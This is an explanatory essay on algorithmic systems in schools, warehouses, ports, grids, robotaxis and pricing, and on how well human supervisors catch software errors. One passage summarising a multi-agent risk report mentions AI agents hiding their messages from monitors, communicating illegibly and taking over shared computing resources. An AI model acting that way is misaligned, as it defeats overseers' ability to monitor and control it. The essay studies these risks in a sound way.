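In 2016 the district spent about $120 million to carry nearly 30,000 students in 650 buses. It staggered school start times so that it could reuse buses, and most schools began at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Under a 1990 policy, schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but nobody enforced it. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) found in *From School Buses to Start Times* that by 2017 elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income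 and start time. About 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, although doctors recommend later starts for teenagers. Poorer students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

In 2017 the district held a contest for better software, and the three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it. Their routing algorithm works in four steps:

1. It assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
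2. For each school, it joins the stops into several alternative sets of bus trips, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. It picks one set per school so that buses can go on to serve other schools.
4. It gives each bus a full itinerary.

Choosing among alternatives in the third step helps because the best routes for one school can leave buses in the wrong place for the next. The algorithm produced a plan that served the existing timetable with 530 buses. In the first year, the district removed only 50 of the 120 spare buses, saving up to $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

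A later case in Kentucky makes that caution look wise. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses the Jefferson County school district, where a contractor's software cut the number of bus routes from 730 to 600. If the number of children stayed the same, each route had to carry about 22 per cent more on average. The service broke down. The post blames the decision to cut so many routes more than the AI, and that seems right.

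Boston ran into trouble when it applied the software to school start times. New times chosen only to save buses could have cut the fleet to 450. The district instead asked for a balance of aims it had chosen after a public consultation: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer young children leaving after 16:00, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and savings to spend in classrooms, all shared out fairly. The software minimised a weighted sum of these aims, with weights that reflected the policymakers' priorities. It repeatedly changed the times of a few schools while holding the rest fixed, until no such change improved the total. The researchers explored tens of thousands of possible trade-offs.

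On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the policy. The new timetable cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 16:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would release up to $18 million for classrooms, while other accounts put the savings at up to $15 million.

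It also changed the times of 84 per cent of the city's 125 public schools. The city council president's office counted 17 elementary schools that would move by two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), an article on Boston.com. Some children who started at 9:30 would start at 7:15. Others would finish at 13:15 or 13:55, hours before their parents left work.

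Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the timetable, and parents filled a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours. On 15 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, paused the plan, and a week later he dropped it. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes his letter explaining that the plan had disrupted families more than the district intended.

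### Unfair times or an unfair process?

One reading is that the algorithm exposed an old inequality and that the people who benefited from it defended it. Joi Ito, who then ran MIT's Media Lab, had co-signed an article against the plan but came to share this view after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although only about 15 per cent of families in the school system were white. The district's own analysis also favoured the plan. Under the old times, 39 per cent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular slot, and no other group was concentrated there. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of every major racial group would have started in that slot.

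Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues instead that families had too little say, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 meetings, but it was about general aims. Families couldn't try out the model, and didn't see how the changes would affect them until the timetable came out, nine months before it was due to start. They also had no procedure for challenging the result. The contest did not require any of this, so the winning team had no reason to build it.

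The first reading is right about the old timetable but less convincing about the protest. A photograph shows only who could get to a meeting, and the NAACP's opposition is hard to explain as a defence of white privilege. The district's analysis also compared the times themselves but left out the cost of adjusting to them. One elementary school's after-school care cost $325 a month per child, or $3,250 over ten months. If the plan had forced families to buy care for about 5,500 more children at that price, their fees would have equalled the district's whole projected saving on buses but would not have appeared in its budget.

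Officials left disruption out of the objective. The Regulatory Review reports that they considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as an aim but ranked others above it. The software could easily have included a limit on any school's move, such as the one-hour limit that the council president, Michelle Wu, called for during the protests. Such a limit would have preserved more of the old inequality, but families might have accepted that trade if someone had shown it to them.

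Dropping the plan also disadvantaged thousands of teenagers, who kept their early starts and had no petition. Chang said that the existing timetable still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. The district kept the new bus routes.

Delarue and Martin later tried again in San Francisco with another researcher, Zhen Lian. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes software fast enough for officials to explore timetables themselves instead of waiting for researchers to deliver one. The officials could see thousands of nearly optimal options and how much each would disrupt existing routines. In 2021 the district changed the times of all 133 schools, and it now saves over $5 million a year. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff, a majority approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics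 Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

The result gives the second reading only limited support. The researchers were evaluating their own system, and San Francisco differs from Boston in many ways besides the software. Also, officials rather than parents explored the options.

### Pace and injuries in warehouses

Families in Boston could at least protest to an elected mayor, but the software that manages warehouse workers belongs to their employer. In many large warehouses, it assigns each task, times it and compares the result with a target. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), an editorial in a Scandinavian journal of occupational health, describes such systems spreading from gig platforms into logistics, retail and healthcare.

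The best evidence on injuries concerns Amazon's robots, which bring shelves to workers who would otherwise walk to them. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) compares injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40 per cent fall in severe injuries, which make people miss work, and a 77 per cent rise in less severe injuries, mainly sprains and strains. If both estimates are right, total injuries rise unless severe injuries were originally at least about twice as common as less severe ones.

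The researchers attribute at least part of the rise to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) adds that the rise was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. In online posts that the researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting, but some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast as people at older sites. The robots removed the need to walk, which had also given workers a break from repetitive movements.

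Earlier figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's finding that in 2019 robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54 per cent more than other sites. Much of the conflict may come from different definitions. The coalition counted an injury as serious if the worker missed work or moved to lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues classed lighter-duty cases as non-severe. Under the latter definition, a company can reduce its recorded severe injuries by moving hurt workers to lighter duties, though this may also help them recover.

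Workers bear some costs that don't appear in injury records. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Injuries More Widespread Than Thought, Study Says* reports a 2023 University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69 per cent of whom said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. The true share could be lower, because people in pain may have been more willing to answer an online survey. Still, the warehouse's productivity figures don't include the wages workers lose by taking this time off.

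The problem extends beyond Amazon to grocery warehouses. *Order Picking Performance in Manual and Semi-Automated Systems* (Koreis, 2026) found that working with automated vehicles put more physical strain on pickers. It recommended that managers monitor pickers' well-being and trigger recovery breaks.

Including physical strain in what the software optimizes might work better than responding to it afterwards. In Danish warehouses, software directs workers through a headset to the goods they must collect. Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *When the manager is an algorithm*, say that the software spreads the lifting unevenly, which raises the risk of back pain for workers who get the heaviest loads. They designed a rule that scores each pallet from 0 to 1. Pallets of light goods spread over a long distance score below 0.5, and pallets of heavy goods close together score above it.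 The rule alternates low-scoring and high-scoring pallets so that each worker averages about 0.5.

In simulations, the rule evened out the daily loads without reducing productivity. These results are preliminary and have not yet been confirmed on a real warehouse shift. But the lifting data should be easy to get. *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue* (Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 85 warehouse workers, used the companies' own records of how much weight each person lifted every day. A warehouse that keeps such records could include lifting in its software's objective, so leaving it out is a choice.

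The workers liked the Danish rule but worried about their performance targets. They didn't always agree with the researchers about which pallets were good, because a heavy pallet that is quick to finish can help a worker hit the target. Balancing the loads may therefore do little for workers whose targets stay the same.

### Autonomy and pay

Targets also affect how much control workers have over their day. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a two-year study of Amazon warehouses, Cheon and Erickson (2025) found that workers resisted imposed rates with small tricks, which sociologists call work games. These games win back a little control but don't change the rate. Workers may not know the rate at all. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the state fined the company under a law that requires employers to disclose quotas,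 though Amazon disputes that it uses fixed quotas.

Some workers prefer software to a boss. In a 2019 experiment at a warehouse in Alibaba's network, researchers told some pickers that an algorithm had set their workload and others that a manager had. UCLA Anderson Review reports that those who believed it was an algorithm found their workload fairer and were 15.6 per cent more productive, after adjusting for differences such as the amount of work assigned. Only 50 people took part. The experiment tested the effect of workers' beliefs about who or what set their workload, so it doesn't show that software shares out work more fairly. Still, workers might understandably prefer an impersonal rule if their managers have favourites.

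Unpaid waiting, as in the routing example, is a large part of delivery work. New York City's labour regulator estimated in 2022 that app-based delivery workers earned about $7 an hour before tips and expenses, once it counted the time they spent waiting for orders. The city then set a minimum pay rate that covers waiting time. That rate reached $21.44 an hour in April 2025. Because they now had to pay for waiting time, some apps reduced it by limiting when workers could log in, which moved part of the cost to workers who could no longer get a shift.

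The most detailed recent study of drivers' earnings covers ride-hailing rather than delivery. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a pricing algorithm that varies fares and pay separately, drivers' average income fell from over £22 an hour to just over £19, adjusted for inflation but before running costs, and they spent more of their time waiting. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and other changes in the market could explain part of the fall. But Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, so customers' reluctance to pay can't be the whole explanation.

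### The dockworkers' contract

Unlike most drivers and pickers, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts had the power to stop the system. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out at ports from Maine to Texas, mainly over pay and automation. The strike ended after three days with an agreement in principle to raise wages by 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides left automation for later.

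They settled it in January 2025, a week before another strike could have begun, and members ratified the contract in February with nearly 99 per cent in favour. The contract runs until September 2030 and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers who meet agreed staffing terms can still bring in semi-automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person for the final step. According to press accounts, the terms include at least one new job for each such crane.

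The union turned its members' jobs into a constraint, in the sense used in the routing problem. Employers can still buy cranes to move more containers, but they gain less from buying them only to cut staff. People disagree about whether this slows the ports. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the ten largest US container ports all used some automation, with mixed effects on performance, so the ban may hurt employers less than they feared.

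In November 2025 the union met dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to organise joint opposition to automation. Its bargaining power protects its members, but not the lorry drivers who queue at terminal gates. Many of these drivers are paid by the load and could spend less time waiting unpaid if the terminal were faster, but drivers took no part in the negotiations.

### What AI agents decide in 2026

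Most claims about AI agents running supply chains come from companies that sell the agents, and there is little independent evidence. The better-documented systems tend to advise, write rules or act within narrow limits.

A simulator from MIT and the warehouse-technology company Mecalux recommends how much stock to hold at each warehouse and how to move it, according to the university's logistics centre (MIT CTL, 2026). A manager still has to adopt the plan.

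AI can also write the rules that other software follows. Trans.info, a transport news site, reports that FM Logistic used Google's AlphaEvolve to find better ways of grouping orders for pickers. The system proposed new algorithms and tested them in a simulated warehouse. The company said a key part of the work was deciding how to score the algorithms. If the score includes walking distance but not weight, a rule that gives one picker all the heavy boxes can still score well.

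Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate discounts and payment terms with some suppliers, within limits the company set. According to a 2022 Harvard Business Review article written partly by Walmart managers, the chatbot reached agreements with 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers in a pilot. Longer payment terms help Walmart's cash flow, but a small supplier may have to borrow while it waits for the money.

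## What happens when automated systems with different owners interact?

Automated systems with different owners can each do their job well and still together produce a result that is worse for all the owners. Critch and Krueger would call this a multi/multi case. This can happen without a bug or bad intentions because each system reacts to conditions that the others help create, and none has an objective that covers the joint result.

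The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 with an example about two roads. In the modern version, everyone in a town drives to the same place at the same time. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road's travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers using it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them choose it and 1 hour if they all do.

The short road is never slower than the long one, so an app that minimises its own user's travel time will always recommend it. Everyone takes it, and the average trip lasts 1 hour. If x is the share of drivers on the short road, the average in hours is

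*(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²*

The average travel time is lowest when half the drivers take each road. Drivers on the long road then take 60 minutes and those on the short road take 30, for an average of 45. Nobody is slower than before, but the split doesn't last because any driver on the long road can save almost half an hour by switching. Each driver who switches slows down everybody on the short road.

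Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, selfish routing takes at most a third longer than the best split. Pigou's roads reach that limit. Real roads jam more abruptly, which can make the loss much larger. If the time on the short road rose with the tenth power of its share of drivers, trips would still average an hour under selfish routing, but about 17 minutes under the best split.

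Competition between apps makes the best split harder to reach. Suppose two apps each serve half the drivers, and each minimises the average travel time of its own users. Each would send two-thirds of its users down the short road, and the overall average would be under 47 minutes. But a third of each app's users would travel for 60 minutes while the others travelled for 40, and those with the longer trip could switch to a rival that always recommended the faster road.

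### Through traffic on side streets

Pigou's example leaves out the people who live along the roads, and so does the objective of a navigation app. When a motorway is jammed, an app can save its user a few minutes by sending her through a residential area, with no weight given to the noise and danger this causes residents.

In 2016 Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled the Los Angeles road network with a growing share of drivers using navigation apps. Average travel times and total distance driven fell, but traffic rose in the towns beside the motorways. This suggests that apps can help drivers as a group while leaving residents of those towns worse off. These results come from a model, though, and few traffic counts separate the effect of apps from ordinary traffic growth.

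Towns have mostly responded by closing roads. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200. Local shops complained that they were losing customers, and a judge struck down the rules later that year because the borough had not obtained the state's approval. In June 2019 the Austrian state of Tyrol banned through traffic from leaving the motorway for village roads on summer weekends. Police turned back about 1,000 vehicles on the first weekend.

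A routing program can also apply bans like these as constraints, which it can't do with residents' complaints. Information about closures has to reach the apps quickly, however. During the wildfires of December 2017, navigation apps were steering drivers towards streets that were empty because the neighbourhood was on fire, and Los Angeles police asked drivers not to rely on the apps.

### Data centres that disconnect together

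Servers can crash if their voltage dips for a moment, so a data centre's protection software monitors the incoming supply and switches the site to batteries, then generators, when it detects trouble. Switching costs the site almost nothing compared with a crash, which can be very expensive, but it suddenly removes a large customer's demand from the grid.

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what happened after a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it from both ends, which is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more voltage dips. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

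Many nearby data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until a person reconnected them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

Both rules make sense separately. Three dips in a minute are a fair sign of an unreliable supply, and reconnecting a line automatically often spares customers a long outage. But data centres in the same area detect the same dips, so sites with the same rule all reach three at the same time. Losing one 50 MW site has little effect on the grid, but if 30 disconnect at once, the grid has 1,500 MW too much power, and both frequency and voltage rise. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for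 losing that much demand.

POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that data-centre companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites disconnect together. His employer is one of the largest owners of data centres, but NERC's account supports him on this point.

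The 2024 event was one of many unexpected losses since 2022 that planning studies had failed to predict, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious type and only the third it has ever issued. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some of the events that led to the alert, more than 1,000 MW disappeared within seconds, faster than operators can respond.

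In the alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to collect each site's protection settings, study what happens if many sites disconnect at once, and install equipment that records how the sites behave during faults. It also asks control rooms to set up direct communication with the sites. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for not doing the work.

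Twelve days before that deadline, Northern Virginia had the largest such event PJM has experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A cable pulled free from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The grid's protection equipment isolated the line correctly, but data centres using 2,970 MW still switched to backup power.

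With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM initially put the total at about 3,800 MW and later at nearly 3,900 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more, and Dominion's figures were preliminary. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes by cutting generation, and the sites returned within half an hour.

PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but the second wave is still a bad sign, because the first data centres to leave the grid created the conditions that made the others leave too. A future event may not stop after two waves. It was also more than twice the size of the similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

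### Robotaxis at dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day, and California's utilities commission said it was looking into the incident.

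Waymo published its own account three days later. Its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it should go ahead. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars had to wait. The company said it had adopted the check when its fleet was smaller, and that it would update the software to detect a widespread power cut and proceed more decisively.

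Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests for help a minute, and cars normally send 8. If a blackout raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 300 in 15 minutes. Asking for help is a cautious rule for one car, just as switching to batteries is for one data centre, but it relies on the other cars not needing help at the same time.

Waymo owned all the cars, but not the power supply or the signals. The power company's failure disabled the city's signals, which overloaded Waymo's remote staff, and the stalled cars then obstructed buses and other drivers. Waymo's figure of 7,000 junctions doesn't show how many cars stalled or for how long.

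### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competing systems can also benefit all their owners at other people's expense. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened to their profit margins. They had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in, for example, how often a station adjusted its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals.

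In the first version of the study, from 2020, stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations forecast demand, stations without rivals and those that adopted it alone should have gained too.

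The study found no sign that station owners had agreed to raise prices, and they may not have needed an agreement. A program that tries out prices can learn that a cut is unprofitable because the rival's program responds quickly. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers didn't see inside the software, and they may have misclassified some stations. Even so, the finding is hard to dismiss because the study compared towns where one station adopted the software with towns where both did.

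### Serving the owner and working together

In 2024 researchers at Oxford published a mathematical account of such situations, which they call delegation games. Several owners each hand their choices to a software agent, and the agents' choices together determine the outcome. The researchers measure failure as the gap between the owners' total benefit and the highest possible total. In Pigou's example, the gap is 15 minutes per driver.

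They proved an upper limit on the shortfall, made up of three kinds of failure:

- **Cooperation:** the agents miss the best joint result, as measured by their own objectives.
- **Alignment:** an agent's objective differs from what its owner wants.
- **Calibration:** the agents' joint choice gives some owners more weight than others.

Any of these problems can be severe while the other two are absent. The apps in Pigou's example are perfectly aligned, since each saves its user as much time as it can, but they fail to cooperate, and better alignment would not fix that. If the apps instead cooperated perfectly to minimise fuel use, they would fail drivers who wanted to arrive sooner, and better coordination would not help those drivers.

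The researchers found that alignment and cooperation together guarantee only a Pareto-efficient result, though they had originally expected the two to be enough. Suppose one plan saves firm A 10 minutes and firm B 2, while another saves A 4 minutes and B 9. The second plan has the higher total, at 13 minutes against 12. If the agents count A's minutes double, they will choose the first, by 22 to 17. That choice is Pareto-efficient because switching to the second plan would hurt A, but it doesn't give the highest total. Someone therefore has to choose the weights when systems interact, just as they do within a single system.

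The model assumes that each owner has exactly one agent and takes no direct action, and calculating the shortfall requires knowing what every owner wants. Its more serious limitation for infrastructure is that it counts only the owners, which leaves out people with no agent in the game, such as residents of a side street. The German pricing programs may have served their owners and cooperated very well, but motorists paid for it.

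### Who can fix a joint failure?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible remedies by who has the power to apply them. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the federal government. It covers only agents built on language models, but its three tiers fit the cases above quite well.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can apply controls | Similar infrastructure case |
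|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | That organisation | Waymo's requests for help |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | The members, through those rules | Data centres on PJM's grid, once connection rules cover their behaviour |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Public bodies and collective action | Rival navigation apps on public streets |

One failure that Reid and colleagues list is human oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene, which is close to what happened in San Francisco. Others are further from today's infrastructure, such as agents that hide their messages to one another from monitors, communicate in ways people can no longer follow, or take over shared computing resources. The remedies get harder to apply from one tier to the next. Waymo could update its own fleet, but a data-centre company that makes its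 sites less sensitive can't stop its neighbours from disconnecting. At the open tier, controls depend on things no single company can supply, such as common standards for identifying agents.

The lighter remedy is a common protocol, under which each owner keeps its own software but follows an agreed rule where its system meets the others. For data centres, the obvious rule is "ride-through", which requires a site to stay connected through voltage dips of a specified depth and length. Owners can also avoid acting in unison by varying their settings. Older German solar installations switched off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, and by 2012 there were enough of them to endanger the grid if they all switched off at once. The government had network companies reset about 315,000 installations to a range of thresholds.

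According to POWER Magazine, sites that ride through disturbances must share their settings with grid planners and let the disturbances reach further into their equipment, which some existing sites can't do without a redesign. In return, the writer asks utilities to publish how their lines reconnect after a fault, because operators can't adapt a site to a sequence they have never seen. This exchange seems fair, since the 2024 failure came from two rules that nobody had compared.

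Voluntary action has been slow, and regulators are now setting requirements. Texas's ride-through rules took effect in August 2026. FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file national standards for computing sites by the end of the year. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that drafts covering sites of 50 MW or more had passed their final ballot. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. However, the first national standards won't include a ride-through minimum, which PJM expects in 2027.

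A central coordinator can share out a burden that somebody has to bear, which a protocol often can't do. In Pigou's town, it could send half the drivers down the long road and swap the groups each day, so that everyone averaged 45 minutes. No single app could offer this without losing customers.

The objection is that whoever coordinates the systems gains power over all their owners. The body that assigns the roads could send its critics the long way, and it would know where everyone was going. It could also keep the benefits of coordination for itself. Suppose drivers value an hour at $20 and the coordinator charges $10 to use the short road. Half of them will pay, because a 30-minute drive plus $10 is as bad for them as an hour's drive. This splits the traffic in the best way, but every driver is as badly off as before, and the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. If petrol stations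 used a common coordinator to set their prices, they would be operating as a cartel.

Even a technical rule can give its author wide discretion. Under PJM's draft ride-through requirements (2026), an existing data centre that PJM judges to be contributing to instability would have 90 days to comply, or less if PJM decides that reliability requires it. An owner facing an expensive redesign would want a way to contest that judgement. But the owner can't see the whole regional grid as PJM can, so leaving the decision to each site would bring back the original problem.

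Protocols seem the better choice where all the owners want to avoid the same failure and engineers can test whether a system complies, as with ride-through. The case for a coordinator is stronger where someone has to lose, as on a crowded road, but only if the coordinator has to publish how it divides the losses and what it does with any money it collects.

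## Do people supervising the software catch its mistakes?

Supervisors catch some of the software's mistakes, but they miss many others and sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Adding a supervisor can therefore increase the total number of mistakes. It can still be worthwhile if the mistakes supervisors prevent are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.

### What a supervisor needs

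Suppose software in a grid control room recommends starting a gas plant because a power line is overloading. To check the recommendation, the supervisor needs time, some information from outside that software, and enough skill to work out what she would have done herself. She also needs the authority to reject it and a reason to do so. She will probably accept recommendations more often if rejecting one means writing a report while accepting it takes one click, or if she expects to be blamed for any rejection that turns out badly.

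The time available is the easiest of these to calculate. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with organisations that run power grids, railways and air traffic to study decisions in those systems. Each possible action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the plant takes 12 minutes to start, the supervisor has 8 minutes to decide. If she needs 3 minutes to test each alternative in a simulator, she can test two. If the plant took 19 minutes to start, she would have 1 minute and could do little except agree.

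Supervisors can lose independent information without noticing. Mussi and colleagues describe how grid engineers now look for solutions by hand and verify them in simulations. An AI assistant might supply both a recommendation and the demand forecast behind it. A supervisor who checks one against the other will find that they agree, even if the forecast is wrong.

### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the software's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

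Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. They had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that pointed out important readings and recommended a response, and half had only the gauges. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

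The aid did not alert students to six events that needed a response. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on six other occasions, and the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the correct reading was in front of them.

Trained professionals make the same errors as students. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that 25 airline pilots missed about half of the automation's failures. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments did not support.

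A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh helps to explain when people stop checking. They asked 24 people to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated system that corrected engine faults, all at the same time. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, 16 people who had only the engine to watch noticed nearly all the faults.

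People can monitor software well when they have nothing else to do, at least for the length of an experiment, but control room operators are rarely in that position. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced both over-trust and automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions to verify the software removed them.

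Some of this inattention is reasonable. If the software is right 98 times out of 100, a person who checks every answer spends nearly all of that effort confirming correct ones.

Attention also declines when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary by the lawyer Htin, gives the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia as an example of this decline. A fault in the automatic throttle left the two engines producing uneven thrust, and the pilots did not notice for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover. Investigators also identified problems with maintenance and training, so inattention was only part of the cause.

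Much of the recent experimental evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses of six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the diagnoses given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The errors evidently misled some doctors despite their training, though a written case provides less independent information for checking the software than a patient or a control room would.

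### Losing the skill to take over

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, after months of watching the process run by itself.

Bainbridge distinguished physical skill from knowledge of the current situation. Someone who controls a plant by hand always has a recent picture of what it is doing, while someone who only watches has to build that picture before acting. She had known operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. She also warned that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The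 most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, if a little rusty, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that staff in a grid or rail control room would still know which switch to use but might be slower to work out what was wrong.

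A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a decline in doctors' detection rates over a much shorter period. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had recently introduced AI for other patients. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Three months into using AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, and differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, so a long career may not protect people from losing skill.

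### Green's case against relying on supervisors

If supervisors often miss errors, laws that depend on supervisors may protect people less than they seem to. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument from a survey of 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. They require three kinds of oversight:

- **No decisions "solely" by machine (20 documents).** The European Union's data-protection law is the model for many of these.
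- **Human discretion (14 documents).** A person must be free to overrule the software. Ten of these documents concern risk scores in American criminal courts and child-welfare services.
- **"Meaningful" involvement (7 documents).** The person must be able to disagree, understand how the software works and consider other information.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do any of this. An agency can satisfy the first requirement with someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and he cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As for meaningful involvement, studies have found that explanations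 can make people trust wrong answers more.

Green also argues that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, defendants have to rely on judges to notice its errors, which judges do poorly. He would instead require agencies to justify using the software at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

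The evidence for his first claim is strong on monitoring, where laboratory findings go back decades, but weaker on overrides. Some of the override experiments he relies on used members of the public with no special training and little information beyond what the algorithm had. Their failures don't show what a trained supervisor with independent information would do.

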